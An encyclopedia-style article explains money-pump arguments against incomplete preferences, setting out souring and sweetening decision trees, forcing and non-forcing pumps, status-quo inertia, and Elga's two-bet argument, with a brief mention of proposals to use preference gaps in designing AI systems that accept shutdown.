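# Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences

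## Preference gaps, decision trees and money pumps

A money pump is a sequence of offers, all known to the agent in advance, through which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists have used money pumps since the 1950s to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The best-known pattern is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A more disputed one is a gap, in which someone prefers neither of two options but does not regard them as equally good. If money-pump arguments work against gaps, a rational agent must be able to rank any two options, however different in kind. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether they work.

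### Gaps and indifference

What an agent ranks are prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery ticket gives its holder a prospect; the certainty of an apple is a prospect of the simplest sort. One relation, weak preference, is enough to define the rest. Write X ≿ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". Then:

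- X ≻ Y (strict preference) means that X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- X ∼ Y (indifference) means that both hold.
- X ∥ Y (a preference gap) means that neither holds.

Completeness is the axiom that, for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. An agent satisfies completeness exactly when it has no preference gaps.

On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern of choice. An agent who must take one of two things will take one, so on this view completeness holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out. Most philosophers, however, take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, so a person can pick one of two things without having judged it at least as good as the other.

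Indifference and preference gaps respond differently to small changes in the options. An agent who cares only about money has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Adding a bill to the first pot makes the agent prefer it, and removing a bill from it instead makes the agent prefer the second. The agent was therefore indifferent between the original pots. Someone might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg, or even a hundred, might not give them one. If so, they have a preference gap between the egg and the album, since they do prefer the egg with the extra money to the egg alone. Adding a million dollars may well settle the matter, but a gap only has to persist through some changes.

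Indifference cannot behave like this if weak preference is transitive, meaning that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z together imply X ≿ Z. Suppose X ∼ Y, and X+ is a slightly better version of X, so that X+ ≻ X. Since X+ ≿ X and X ≿ Y, transitivity gives X+ ≿ Y. If Y ≿ X+ also held, then X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X+ would give X ≿ X+, which contradicts X+ ≻ X. So X+ ≻ Y, which means that any improvement to X breaks the tie.

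For much the same reason, no scale of numbers can represent the person's attitude to the egg and the album. If the two had different numbers, the person would prefer the one with the higher number. If the numbers were equal, the egg with a dollar would have a higher number than the album, but the person does not prefer it to the album. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference under risk, uses such a scale. On this theory, X ≿ Y if and only if the probability-weighted average of the utilities of X's outcomes is at least as high as that of Y's. The theory can therefore hold only of agents whose preferences are complete. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, also assumes completeness when he builds pumps for the theory's other axioms, which are transitivity, continuity and the full version of independence. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough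 chance of a much better or much worse prospect never reverses a strict preference. Independence requires that a strict preference between two prospects survives mixing each, at the same odds, with the same third prospect.

The completeness axiom looked doubtful from the start. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) included comparability in their definition of a rational ranking but conceded that readers might find this excessive. They asked whether it makes sense to say that the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They responded by applying the axiom only to sets of alternatives that the agent can compare, which leaves open whether rationality requires anyone to compare the rest. Such doubts have had a formal literature since the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1962 work.

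### Sourings

A sweetening of a prospect A, written A+, is A made certainly better in one respect the agent cares about. A souring, written A−, is A made certainly worse in one such respect. Money is the usual example, but anything else the agent values would work. An agent who does not mind losing money does nothing irrational by giving it away, so an exploiter would have to take something that agent does care about.

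Gustafsson assumes that if a rational agent strictly prefers X to Y, some souring X− satisfies X ≻ X− ≻ Y. The agent would therefore accept a small charge to get X rather than Y, so it cannot avoid every pump by refusing ever to pay for what it prefers. If an agent cares only about things that come in lumps, such as whole coins, and finds even one coin too much, the exploiter can instead charge a small probability of losing a coin.

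Gaps need a different assumption. Indifference and gaps are both symmetrical relations, and if gaps did not survive some sourings, one could replace every indifference in an agent's preferences with a gap and make the agent no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore treats this survival as part of what he means by a gap, and counts two prospects as indifferent if any souring of either one would break the tie. His substantive assumption is about symmetry. If a gap between X and Y survives some worsening of X, he holds, a rational agent's gap also survives some worsening of Y, because the perplexity that swallows a small loss on one side should swallow one on the other. It follows that whenever a rational agent has a gap between A and B, there is a souring of A such that

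A ≻ A− ∥ B ∥ A.

The agent prefers A to its soured version, A−, but has a preference gap between B and each of them. To money-pump this agent, an exploiter will try to move it from A to B and then from B to A−.

The symmetry assumption is difficult to apply when someone cannot compare existing with never having existed, because it is hard to say what a slightly worse version of never having existed would be. Gustafsson excludes such cases by restricting the theory to outcomes that could follow from some choice the agent might face. That seems fair, since a money pump has to consist of choices.

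### Trees, plans and backward induction

Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. The agent picks which branch to take at a choice node, while a random event determines the branch at a chance node. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent could reach while following the plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Homer's Ulysses as its example of a decision tree with two choice nodes. Before he passes the island of the sirens, he can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail unbound. If he sails unbound, he will choose again when he hears the song, either to sail on or to stay. As he sets out, he ranks these three plans. He would most like to sail past unbound, then to get home with the humiliation of the ropes, and last to stay on the island for good. But he knows that the song will change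 his preferences and make him want to stay.

Backward induction, which theorists also call sophisticated choice, solves the tree by starting at the last node. Ulysses sees that he would stay if he reached that node, so he rules out the branch on which he sails on. His first choice is then between the ropes and the island, and he chooses the ropes.

In the money pumps at issue here, the agent's preferences do not change. If Ulysses's preferences were steady, he would sail on when he reached the island, so he could safely leave port unbound and would get what he wanted most. More generally, in any tree without chance nodes, an agent who uses backward induction always reaches its favourite outcome if its preferences are fixed, contain no cycles and strictly favour one of any two outcomes. So when an agent with foresight and steady preferences ends up with less than it could have had, there is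 reason to suspect that the preferences themselves are at fault.

Under this method, what Ulysses should do at the island depends only on what he can still reach from there, not on the paths he has already passed up. Gustafsson states this as a principle, decision-tree separability: what it is rational to choose at a point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can reach from that point. Some defenders of preference gaps reject this principle.

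### The pump against cyclic preferences

Davidson and colleagues published the first example of a money pump and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000 (A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because he values one step in rank more than an extra $500. But he prefers C to A because he values an extra $1,000 more than two steps in rank. The head of department, who knows his preferences, charges him $25 to move from C to B and another $25 to move from B to A, then points out that he would rather have C.

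The three philosophers used the story to supplement another argument. They concluded that Mr. S.'s preferences make a rational choice among the three jobs impossible, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the payments to prove anything. He dates the term "money pump" to 1965.

Mr. S. loses money because he treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose that he starts with A, the full professorship, and knows that up to three offers are coming: C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, then A− in exchange for B, where A− is A minus a small fee. The offers stop as soon as he refuses one. At the third offer, he would accept, because he prefers A− to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A−, while refusing it would leave him with C. Assume that he prefers C to A−, just as he prefers C to A. He would then refuse the second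 offer, so accepting the first leads to C, while refusing it leaves him with A. He accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with a job he prefers to the one he started with, without paying anything.

Foresight thus blocks the simplest pump, but Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* showed that it does not block them all, contrary to what many theorists had believed for some years. His persistent exploiter repeats any refused offer at the next stage, up to a fixed number of stages. At the last stage the agent will trade, because it prefers what is offered to what it holds. At every earlier stage it can work out that it will go on trading afterwards, so trading now means finishing one step further round the cycle, and it prefers each step to the one before. It therefore trades at every stage, paying each time, and goes all the way round the cycle.

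Backward induction in this version requires the agent to trust its own future rationality even at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally, and it might reasonably lose that trust. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later designed a pump that avoids the problem. Mr. S. again holds A. The exploiter first offers him A−; if he declines, B; and if he declines that, C. If he declines all three, he keeps A. At the last offer he would take C over A. At the second he is in effect choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first he is choosing between A− and B, so he takes A−. He pays immediately for a job he could have kept for free by declining all three offers. Because the rational first move ends the tree, he never has to predict how he would behave after an irrational choice.

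### From the pump to the argument

A money-pump argument is an inference from a set-up, the money pump, to the conclusion that the preferences which lead an agent through it are irrational. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have disputed both steps of the classic argument: that cyclic preferences expose an agent to exploitation, and that such an agent cannot be rational. Rabinowicz accepts the first step and doubts the second.

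The inference has force only if the agent knows the whole set-up beforehand. Suppose someone sells an umbrella for $5 on a bright morning and buys it back for $10 when it starts to rain. They end up with the same umbrella and $5 less, while a dealer who had read the forecast makes a profit. The seller lost money because they lacked information, not because anything was wrong with their preferences. Rabinowicz concludes that a pragmatic argument of this kind must assume the agent knows at least as much as the exploiter. Otherwise, the loss could be due to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

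Gustafsson uses two further premises to conclude from the loss that the preferences are irrational. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly, in a currency one cares about, for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation. Given the second premise, it does not matter that cynical heads of department are rare. On this argument, Mr. S.'s combination of preferences is irrational even if he never loses money because of it.

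Rabinowicz replies that people can have good grounds for attitudes that expose them to loss. Someone who expects to be brainwashed tomorrow into being too sceptical about a claim is right not to lower today's probability for it to match the one they expect to have tomorrow. Yet Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker can offer such a person bets, some now and some later, that together guarantee a loss. Rabinowicz argues that if exploitability does not prove irrationality in this case, it need not prove it for preference cycles either, since a cycle can arise from sensible comparisons along several dimensions. The analogy is imperfect because the bookmaker profits from a change in the person's beliefs between bets, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences at the last offer as at the first.

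A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences rationally require it to go along at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but at some step the agent could just as rationally do something else. The pump that starts by offering Mr. S. the soured professorship is forcing, because he has a strict preference at each node. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023), motivated by a proposal to use preference gaps in designing AI systems that accept being shut down, names the corresponding kinds of immunity. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. It is opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An agent with both properties is invulnerable.

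The distinction matters more for gaps than for cycles. If an agent has a gap between A− and B, its preferences neither require nor forbid taking A−. To show that such an agent is irrational, a critic has to either find a pump that forces it to pay or explain what is wrong with preferences that merely permit it to pay.

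## The single-souring money pump

The simplest money pump against preference gaps consists of two offers. Someone holds an apple (A) and may swap it for an orange (B). If they keep the apple, the offers end. If they swap, they may then buy the apple back by handing over the orange and a dollar. That would leave them with A−, the apple and a dollar less than they started with. They know about both offers from the beginning. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump, since only the apple comes in a soured version. The person's preferences are the ones that, on his assumptions, come with any gap:

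A ≻ A− ∥ B ∥ A.

They cannot say whether they would rather have the apple or the orange, and a dollar would not settle the question.

An agent with an apple (A) swaps it for an orange (B), then trades the orange and a dollar to get the apple back (A−). Neither trade goes against their preferences, because they do not prefer the apple to the orange, or the orange to the apple less a dollar. But after both trades, they have paid a dollar for an apple that was already theirs, though they would never have traded A for A− directly. This can happen because a lack of preference is not transitive. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, but prefers A to A−.

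An agent with complete and transitive preferences cannot get into this position. To make the swap without going against a preference, it must not prefer A to B, so by completeness B ≿ A. To then buy A back, it must not prefer B to A−, so A− ≿ B. Transitivity gives A− ≿ A, which contradicts A ≻ A−. The agent will therefore turn down at least one of the offers, even if it treats each offer as its last. An agent that is indifferent between the two fruits might make the swap, but it would then keep the orange, because swapping back would cost a dollar for a fruit it likes no better.

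Gustafsson reports Rabinowicz's suggestion that we picture a person with a gap as undecided between two complete rankings. The first puts the orange above the apple, and the apple above the apple less a dollar. The second puts the apple first, then the apple less a dollar, then the orange. The first ranking supports the swap, and the second supports the buy-back. Neither supports doing both, since both put the apple above the apple less a dollar. The person loses a dollar by acting on one ranking and then on the other. Gustafsson objects that this description suits someone who considers each offer in isolation. With foresight, even someone acting on the first ranking would make the swap only if they expected to keep the orange. Rabinowicz replies by supposing that they do expect this, but are mistaken.

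### Earlier versions

Gustafsson credits the pump to Ruth Chang. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on incommensurable values, Chang imagines sitting down to a steaming cup of tea when someone offers her coffee in exchange. The two drinks are incomparable in taste, so she takes the coffee. Before she can sip it, she gets an offer of tea that is not quite as hot or fresh as the first. This tea is also incomparable with the coffee, so she trades again and ends up with a worse cup of tea than the one she had.

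Chang was writing about value, not trying to show that preferences must be complete. Her targets were philosophers who held that a choice between incomparable options can still be justified. Joseph Raz, for instance, thought that reason narrows the options to those that are eligible and the will then picks one, with justification whichever it picks. Chang argued that both trades could then be justified, and someone who kept trading like this could end up with a life barely worth living. She called such people "merit pumps" and challenged her opponents to explain, without an ad hoc rule, how practical reason stops anyone from becoming one. She considered this the less serious of her two objections. She also allowed that some opponents might have an answer, including Elijah Millgram, whose view ties the justification of a choice to earlier choices.

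Losses can add up with the apple and the orange too. A dollar already paid is gone whichever fruit the person holds next, so in a second round they would swap the apple less a dollar for the orange less a dollar. They could then pay another dollar to get the apple back, leaving them with the apple less two dollars. If subtracting the same sum from both options never creates a preference between them, the person will have no preference against the next trade, however much they have already paid.

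In the story about tea, the drinker may not know that the second offer is coming. If she does not, her loss could be due to ignorance, as with the umbrella sold on a bright morning. In Gustafsson's version, the offers form a tree that the agent can see in full, so ignorance cannot explain the loss. He also states the case in terms of preferences instead of value, so that it bears on the completeness axiom.

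Chang herself believed that when neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, they can still stand in a fourth relation, which she called being "on a par". Martin Peterson (not the Petersen of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*) argued in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007) that this relation leads to a money pump too. His central premise was that choosing a less valuable object over a more valuable one is not permitted. Gustafsson thinks the argument goes wrong at the first trade. Peterson holds that this trade must be permitted, but this follows only if the agent ignores what it might do afterwards. An agent that looks ahead may have a reason to refuse.

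Gustafsson also cites John Broome (1999, 2000) for a more general principle about such trees. Suppose an agent knows they can either take X or move on to a choice between Y and a soured version of X. On this principle, it is irrational to move on and then take the soured X, whether or not the agent owned X to begin with. It would be just as irrational for someone who started with the orange to pass up a free apple and then pay a dollar for one.

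### Why the loss is not forced

Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza introduced the distinction between forcing and non-forcing money pumps in 2010, and the single-souring pump is non-forcing. A person who has made the swap does not prefer A− to B, so they can keep the orange without going against any preference. They could also have refused the swap. Mr. S.'s cyclic preferences could force him to pay for his own professorship, but the preferences of someone with a gap allow them either to pay or to avoid paying.

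The pump shows that incomplete preferences alone do not rule out a sure loss, but not that every agent who has them must suffer one. Nor is it clear how likely the loss is, because the preferences do not determine how the agent chooses when it has no preference between its options. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each node will make both trades a quarter of the time, while an agent that always keeps what it has will never make the first trade. An agent could also adopt a rule against accepting a worse version of something it has given up. In this tree, such a rule would prevent the loss without requiring the agent to act against any of its preferences. Gustafsson accepts that extra requirements of this kind might block a non-forcing pump.

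Peterson holds that when two options are on a par, it is permissible to choose either. Gustafsson thinks this is true when the agent is indifferent between them, but that when there is a preferential gap, each choice is neither permitted nor prohibited, though it is not irrational. He grants that the difference does not matter here, since on both views the agent's preferences give it no reason to avoid either trade considered alone.

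A critic of preferential gaps can still say that an agent who makes both trades has made a mistake. It has knowingly ended up with something worse than what it could have kept, which Gustafsson counts as irrational in itself. He thinks the mistake is the first trade and argues that an agent with foresight should keep the apple. If he is right, the single-souring pump does not threaten a rational agent with gaps, because such an agent would never make the first trade.

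### The exploiter's profit

The pump is also a poor way to make money. The exploiter has to give up an orange before having any chance of getting a dollar. If the person then keeps the orange, the exploiter has traded an orange for an apple, which may not be a trade the exploiter wanted. The person has no complaint, since they did not prefer the apple to the orange.

Some arithmetic shows when the scheme is worth trying. Suppose that having an apple in place of an orange costs the exploiter the equivalent of v dollars, and that a person who has made the swap will go on to the buy-back with probability q. With probability q the exploiter recovers the apple's replacement, the orange, and gains a dollar; otherwise the exploiter is v dollars down. The expected profit from each swap is

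q − (1 − q)v

dollars, which is positive only if v is less than q/(1 − q). If the person is equally likely to keep the orange or buy back the apple, the exploiter should go ahead only if v is below one dollar. An exploiter who does not care which fruit they have risks nothing and might gain a dollar. The objection therefore shows that the scheme is unreliable, not that it can never pay.

One could object that the exploiter's profit is irrelevant, because the argument concerns the agent's rationality, and an agent that ends up with A− when it could have had A has done badly whether or not anyone else gains. Gustafsson replies that this standard would condemn clearly rational preferences. Someone could face an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little to the money they have received. They can stop at any point and keep the money, but if they accept every offer, they must return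 all of it and pay a fee. Wherever they stop, they could have had more by accepting one more offer. Every plan therefore leaves them with less than some other plan would have, even though they merely prefer more money to less.

Gustafsson concludes that paying for something one would have kept by refusing all the exploiter's offers shows irrationality, but merely missing out on a sure gain does not. His example, however, depends on the series of offers having no end. In a finite tree, an agent whose strict preferences contain no cycles always has at least one plan whose outcome is not worse, by its own preferences, than any other plan's. A critic could therefore treat missing out on a sure gain as irrational in finite trees only. Petersen's notion of an opportunistic agent, which never passes up a sure gain, is similar. By either standard, buying back the apple is a loss, since the person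 could have kept it by refusing the swap.

### Souring both options

In the single-souring pump, a cautious person can avoid all risk by keeping the apple. The dual-souring money pump removes this option. Gustafsson traces it to Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), a comment on Teddy Seidenfeld's argument that if one of the standard axioms has to go, it should be ordering (completeness and transitivity) and not independence. The pump predates Chang's tea and coffee example by nine years.

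It uses a soured version of each fruit, and requires these preferences:

A ≻ A− ∥ B ≻ B− ∥ A ∥ B.

At the first node, the agent picks which of two further choices it will face. One is between the apple less a dollar and the orange, and the other is between the orange less a dollar and the apple. Since the agent has a preferential gap between the two options in each pair, its preferences allow it to take the fruit less a dollar in either case. If it does, it could have had the same fruit and kept the dollar on the other branch. Its preferences therefore permit a sure loss whichever way it goes at the first node, so caution there no longer protects it.

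Two plans still avoid the loss, because each branch also offers a fruit at no charge, which the agent can take without going against any of its preferences. The dual-souring pump is therefore non-forcing as well. Unlike in the single-souring pump, the agent cannot make itself safe with its first move and has to rely on what it will do with its second.

The exploiter also faces the same problem as before. Suppose the agent starts with the apple. It may finish with the apple, the orange, or either fruit less a dollar, and it has paid for something it already had only if it finishes with the apple less a dollar. If it finishes with the orange less a dollar, it has exchanged its apple for something it likes no less. By Petersen's standard it has still made a mistake, because it missed the chance to get the orange for free.

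Gustafsson makes the same complaint about a similar tree for cyclic preferences, even though the agent there is certain to pay. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A chooses among three branches, each offering a soured option that they strictly prefer to the unsoured alternative. But if they start with A, they may end up with a soured version of C. They have then paid, but not for something they already owned, and they still prefer the soured C to A.

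To profit reliably from gaps in an agent's preferences, an exploiter would need a decision tree in which the agent has no rational alternative to paying for what it started with. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is meant to be such a tree, and it uses the agent's caution to exploit it.

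## Myopic choice, refusal to trade and missed gains

How much an agent loses because of a preference gap depends on how it chooses when it has no preference between its options. One simple method is to toss a coin at each offer. An agent that does this is choosing myopically, because it ignores the offers still to come.

Such an agent makes both trades in the single-souring pump a quarter of the time, so its expected loss is 25 cents. If it goes through the pump n times, starting with a fresh apple each time, its expected loss is n/4 dollars. The chance that it never pays is (3/4)ⁿ, which is below 6 percent after ten rounds.

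An exploiter can also reuse the same two pieces of fruit. Suppose the exploiter keeps offering whichever fruit the agent does not hold, charging nothing for the orange and a dollar for the apple. After each toss, the agent is equally likely to hold either fruit. From the second offer on, it therefore has a 1/2 chance of being offered the apple and a 1/2 chance of accepting it, so it pays a dollar with probability 1/4. After n offers its expected loss is (n − 1)/4 dollars, or $24.75 after a hundred offers.

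Repetition also makes the pump a better business. As before, let v be what it costs the exploiter, in dollars, to have an apple in place of an orange. The exploiter finishes in that position half the time, however many offers there are, while the payments keep adding up. The expected profit is

(n − 1)/4 − v/2

dollars, which is positive once n is greater than 2v + 1. If v is $3, eight offers are enough.

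But the agent's preferences do not require any of these payments. An agent with the same preferences that accepted each offer with probability 1/10 would lose only about 5 cents per offer in the long run. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that, under fairly weak conditions, no forcing pump works, even on a myopic agent.

### Reconsidering a plan

A naive agent looks ahead. At each node it picks the best plan still available and takes the next step, without considering whether it will later depart from that plan. An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no best plan, so it needs a rule for which plans are good enough. The usual rule is maximality, which lets the agent choose an option unless it strictly prefers another available one.

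At the first node of the single-souring pump, the available plans lead to A, B and A−. The agent prefers A to A−, which rules out A−. It prefers nothing to A and nothing to B, so the maximal options are

{A, B}.

Suppose it settles on B and makes the swap. At the second node it looks again. A is no longer available, and the agent has no preference between the two options that remain, so the maximal options are now

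{B, A−}.

It may therefore take A−, which it ruled out one step earlier. If it tosses a coin whenever it has more than one maximal option, it ends up with A− one time in four, just as often as the myopic agent.

The agent's preferences are the same at both nodes. A− was left off the first list only because the agent prefers A to it, and A is no longer available after the swap.

Gustafsson finds a similar lapse in agents with cyclic preferences. Maximality gives Mr. S. no answer when he compares all the jobs at once, because for each job there is another he prefers. Gustafsson therefore tries a rule that excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. This excludes the soured professorship, A−, but leaves the other three jobs. Mr. S. can then aim for the associate professorship, B, and accept the first two trades to get it. By the third offer, he can no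 longer get the unsoured professorship, and he must trade B for A− because he prefers A−. An agent with a preferential gap between A− and B could just as well keep B as planned.

### Keeping the status quo

A naive agent would be safe in this tree if it kept to its plan unless it came to prefer something else. An agent can also be cautious by keeping what it has unless it prefers the alternative. Truman Bewley built habits of this kind into a theory of choice that he first circulated in 1986. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The person prefers one lottery to another only if its expected value is higher on every distribution in the set. When the distributions disagree, the person has a preference gap and stays with the status quo. Bewley calls this the inertia assumption.

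An agent that trades only for what it strictly prefers keeps the apple in the single-souring pump. If its strict preferences are transitive, a longer series of trades cannot leave it with a soured version of what it started with either, because it prefers each thing it trades for to everything it held before.

Bewley thought that inertia could explain some familiar economic behaviour, including why people who disagree seldom bet with each other outside casinos and race tracks. If two people each assign a single probability to an event and those probabilities differ, there is always a bet that both would like to make. On Bewley's theory, they will not bet unless the lowest probability that one gives the event is above the highest that the other gives it.

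He does not claim that rationality requires inertia. It would be equally rational, he says, to choose something that one cannot compare with the status quo. He also sees that it is hard to say what the status quo is for someone who chooses a plan for a whole lifetime of decisions, and he gives three versions of the assumption:

- When an alternative comes as a complete surprise, the person changes plans only if the new plan is better than the old one on every distribution.
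- When the person foresees a new alternative, the plan makes use of it only if doing so is better on every distribution than leaving it out.
- When the person has simply not planned for an alternative, they use it only if it is an improvement from the point of view of the moment when they notice it.

Bewley says that any of these versions prevents money pumps, but inertia is not always what prevents them. The first version does not apply to the agent in a money pump, because that agent knows about every offer in advance. Bewley allows that an agent that foresees a series of offers might make some intransitive choices along the way. Another of his assumptions, that people follow undominated plans, protects such an agent. An undominated plan is one that no other plan beats on every distribution. In the single-souring pump, making neither trade dominates making both, so an agent that follows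 an undominated plan from start to finish avoids the loss, even if it swaps the apple for the orange.

Other economists have used gaps to explain why people so often keep what they have, whether they start with the apple or the orange. Behavioural economists usually explain this by saying that owning a thing changes a person's preferences. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as a different agent whenever their possessions change, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. He proposes that preferences are fixed but incomplete. Keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, and he sees no reason to expect people to grow out of it. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues more generally that people can violate completeness without making decisions that leave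 them worse off, since they can keep what they have until they get a clearly better offer.

*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, separates a person's evaluation of options from the policy they use to choose when that evaluation is incomplete. On this view, reluctance to trade is part of the policy, and psychologists have been wrong to attribute it to a special aversion to losses. The article also discusses "coherently arbitrary" policies, under which a person might make an arbitrary first choice and then keep later choices consistent with it. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, the philosopher Toby Handfield responds to arguments by Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels that "better than" is not transitive. He suggests that rational agents might regard some of the options in Temkin's and Rachels's examples as incommensurate and keep the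 status quo as a reasonable rule of thumb.

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, described an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. He argued that nobody can exploit it by offering these trades, even though no utility function over pizza toppings describes its preferences. He proposed thinking of such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over trades. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw the earlier claim that the agent does nothing wrong, and give an example in which its vetoes make it miss gains.

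### The single-sweetening tree

In their example, John and David share a pizza and trade it only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They start with a mushroom pizza. John would veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom and the two trades together would have got them pepperoni.

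The single-sweetening tree has the same structure. The agent holds an apple (A) and may swap it for an orange (B). If it swaps, it may then exchange the orange for an apple and a dollar (A+). It prefers A+ to A but has a preference gap between B and each of the others. If it trades only for what it strictly prefers, it refuses the orange, never gets the second offer, and keeps its apple when it could have had an apple and a dollar.

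Different ways of resolving preferential gaps do well in different decision trees. The table also includes an agent that accepts every trade unless it strictly prefers what it already has.

| How the agent settles gaps | Chance of ending with A− in the souring tree | Chance of ending with A in the sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at each offer | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Reconsiders its plan at each node, tossing a coin between maximal options | 1/4 | 0 |
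| Trades only for what it strictly prefers | 0 | 1 |
| Trades unless it strictly prefers what it has | 1 | 0 |

The naive agent gets a zero in the last column because it compares whole plans. At the first node of the sweetening tree, its maximal options are B and A+, since it prefers A+ to A, and it must accept the swap to reach either. It might still stop at B (the orange), but it does not prefer A+ to B.

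No myopic agent can be sure of both avoiding the loss and getting every gain. Let s be the probability that it accepts B for A, and q the probability that it accepts A− for B. In the souring tree it takes the loss with probability sq, and in the sweetening tree it misses the gain with probability 1 − s. In a third tree, it starts with B and may swap it for A−, and then A− for B+ (an orange and a dollar). It misses this gain with probability 1 − q. It is sure to get both gains only if it always accepts both kinds of swap, but then it always takes the loss in the souring tree. An agent that always refuses to trade avoids the loss but misses both gains.

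How serious the missed gain is depends on the standard. An agent that always keeps its apple does not violate Gustafsson's standard. In the terms of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the agent is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

It also matters what the agent knows. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who proposed using preference gaps to make AI systems accept being shut down, raised this in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. He argued that if a myopic agent does not realise that A+ will be on offer later, its mistake is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Wentworth replied that the problem is more general, because even an agent that thinks about the future usually cannot know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat the swap as a lottery. Suppose there is an even chance that A+ will be offered. An agent that accepts the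 orange, and plans to take A+ if it can, then faces an even chance of A+ and B. It may well have a preference gap between this lottery and A. If so, it gives up a chance of A+ by refusing the orange, but not a sure gain.

Thornley's answer does not excuse an agent that could have planned for a later offer and did not. Bewley gives an example. A person will earn 3 units of income in a bad year or 5 in a good one, and can borrow now against that income without interest. They think the probability of a bad year is between 1/6 and 1/3. There is also a small chance that someone will offer them insurance before the year comes. The insurance would pay 2 units in a bad year for each unit they give up in a good one. If they ignore this possibility, borrowing 2 units is an undominated plan, which leaves them 1 unit to spend in a bad year and 3 in a good one.

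Suppose the insurance does come along. Buying a little of it would raise their expected utility if the probability of a bad year is 1/3 but lower it if the probability is 1/6. They therefore have no preference for buying it, and under the loosest version of inertia they don't buy it. Yet if they had taken the possible offer into account at the start, they could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure the extra amount if they could. That would have raised their expected utility at every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer was. Bewley concludes that it is not rational to ignore the possibility. He still defends the loose version of inertia, because nobody can plan a whole life in advance and sticking to rough plans makes life simpler.

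### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a missed gain of this kind in an argument about belief. In his example, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think such evidence is too thin to support an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and that a rational person's probability should be a range, say from 10 to 80 percent. Elga argues that perfect rationality rules out such a range.

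Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow is the range from 10 to 80 percent, and they care only about money. They will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. The bet against rain wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The bet on rain wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. They know about both offers from the start and will learn nothing new about the weather in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

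If p is the probability of rain, the bets have these expected values in dollars:

- against rain: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p
- on rain: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

The first is positive when p is below 60 percent, and the second when p is above 40 percent. Someone with an exact probability will therefore want at least one of the bets. For someone with the range from 10 to 80 percent, the bet against rain is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and the bet on rain anything from −$7.50 to $10. They have a preference gap between accepting and refusing each bet, so it seems that they may refuse both. They would then finish with nothing when they could have had $5 for certain by accepting both. An agent that tosses a coin for each bet refuses both a quarter of the time, and an agent that keeps the status quo always refuses both.

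Bewley's second version of inertia also fails here. His proof that some undominated plan has the inertia property assumes, roughly, that the new alternatives are independent of one another, but these two bets depend on the same event. Accepting the second bet is never better on every distribution than refusing it, so inertia requires the agent to refuse it. The agent must then evaluate the first bet alone, and inertia requires refusing that as well. The only plan with the inertia property is therefore to refuse both bets, and accepting both dominates it.

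Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets is irrational. He admits he has no further argument for it and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already considered a similar case and accepted the result that Elga finds absurd. Levi thought an agent need not use the same probability distribution for both decisions, and that requiring this would make people's judgments too rigid over time. Teddy Seidenfeld was also unmoved. He had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds, and he remarked that cowards may be rational. Both Levi and Seidenfeld accept the missed gain without treating the two bets as one plan.

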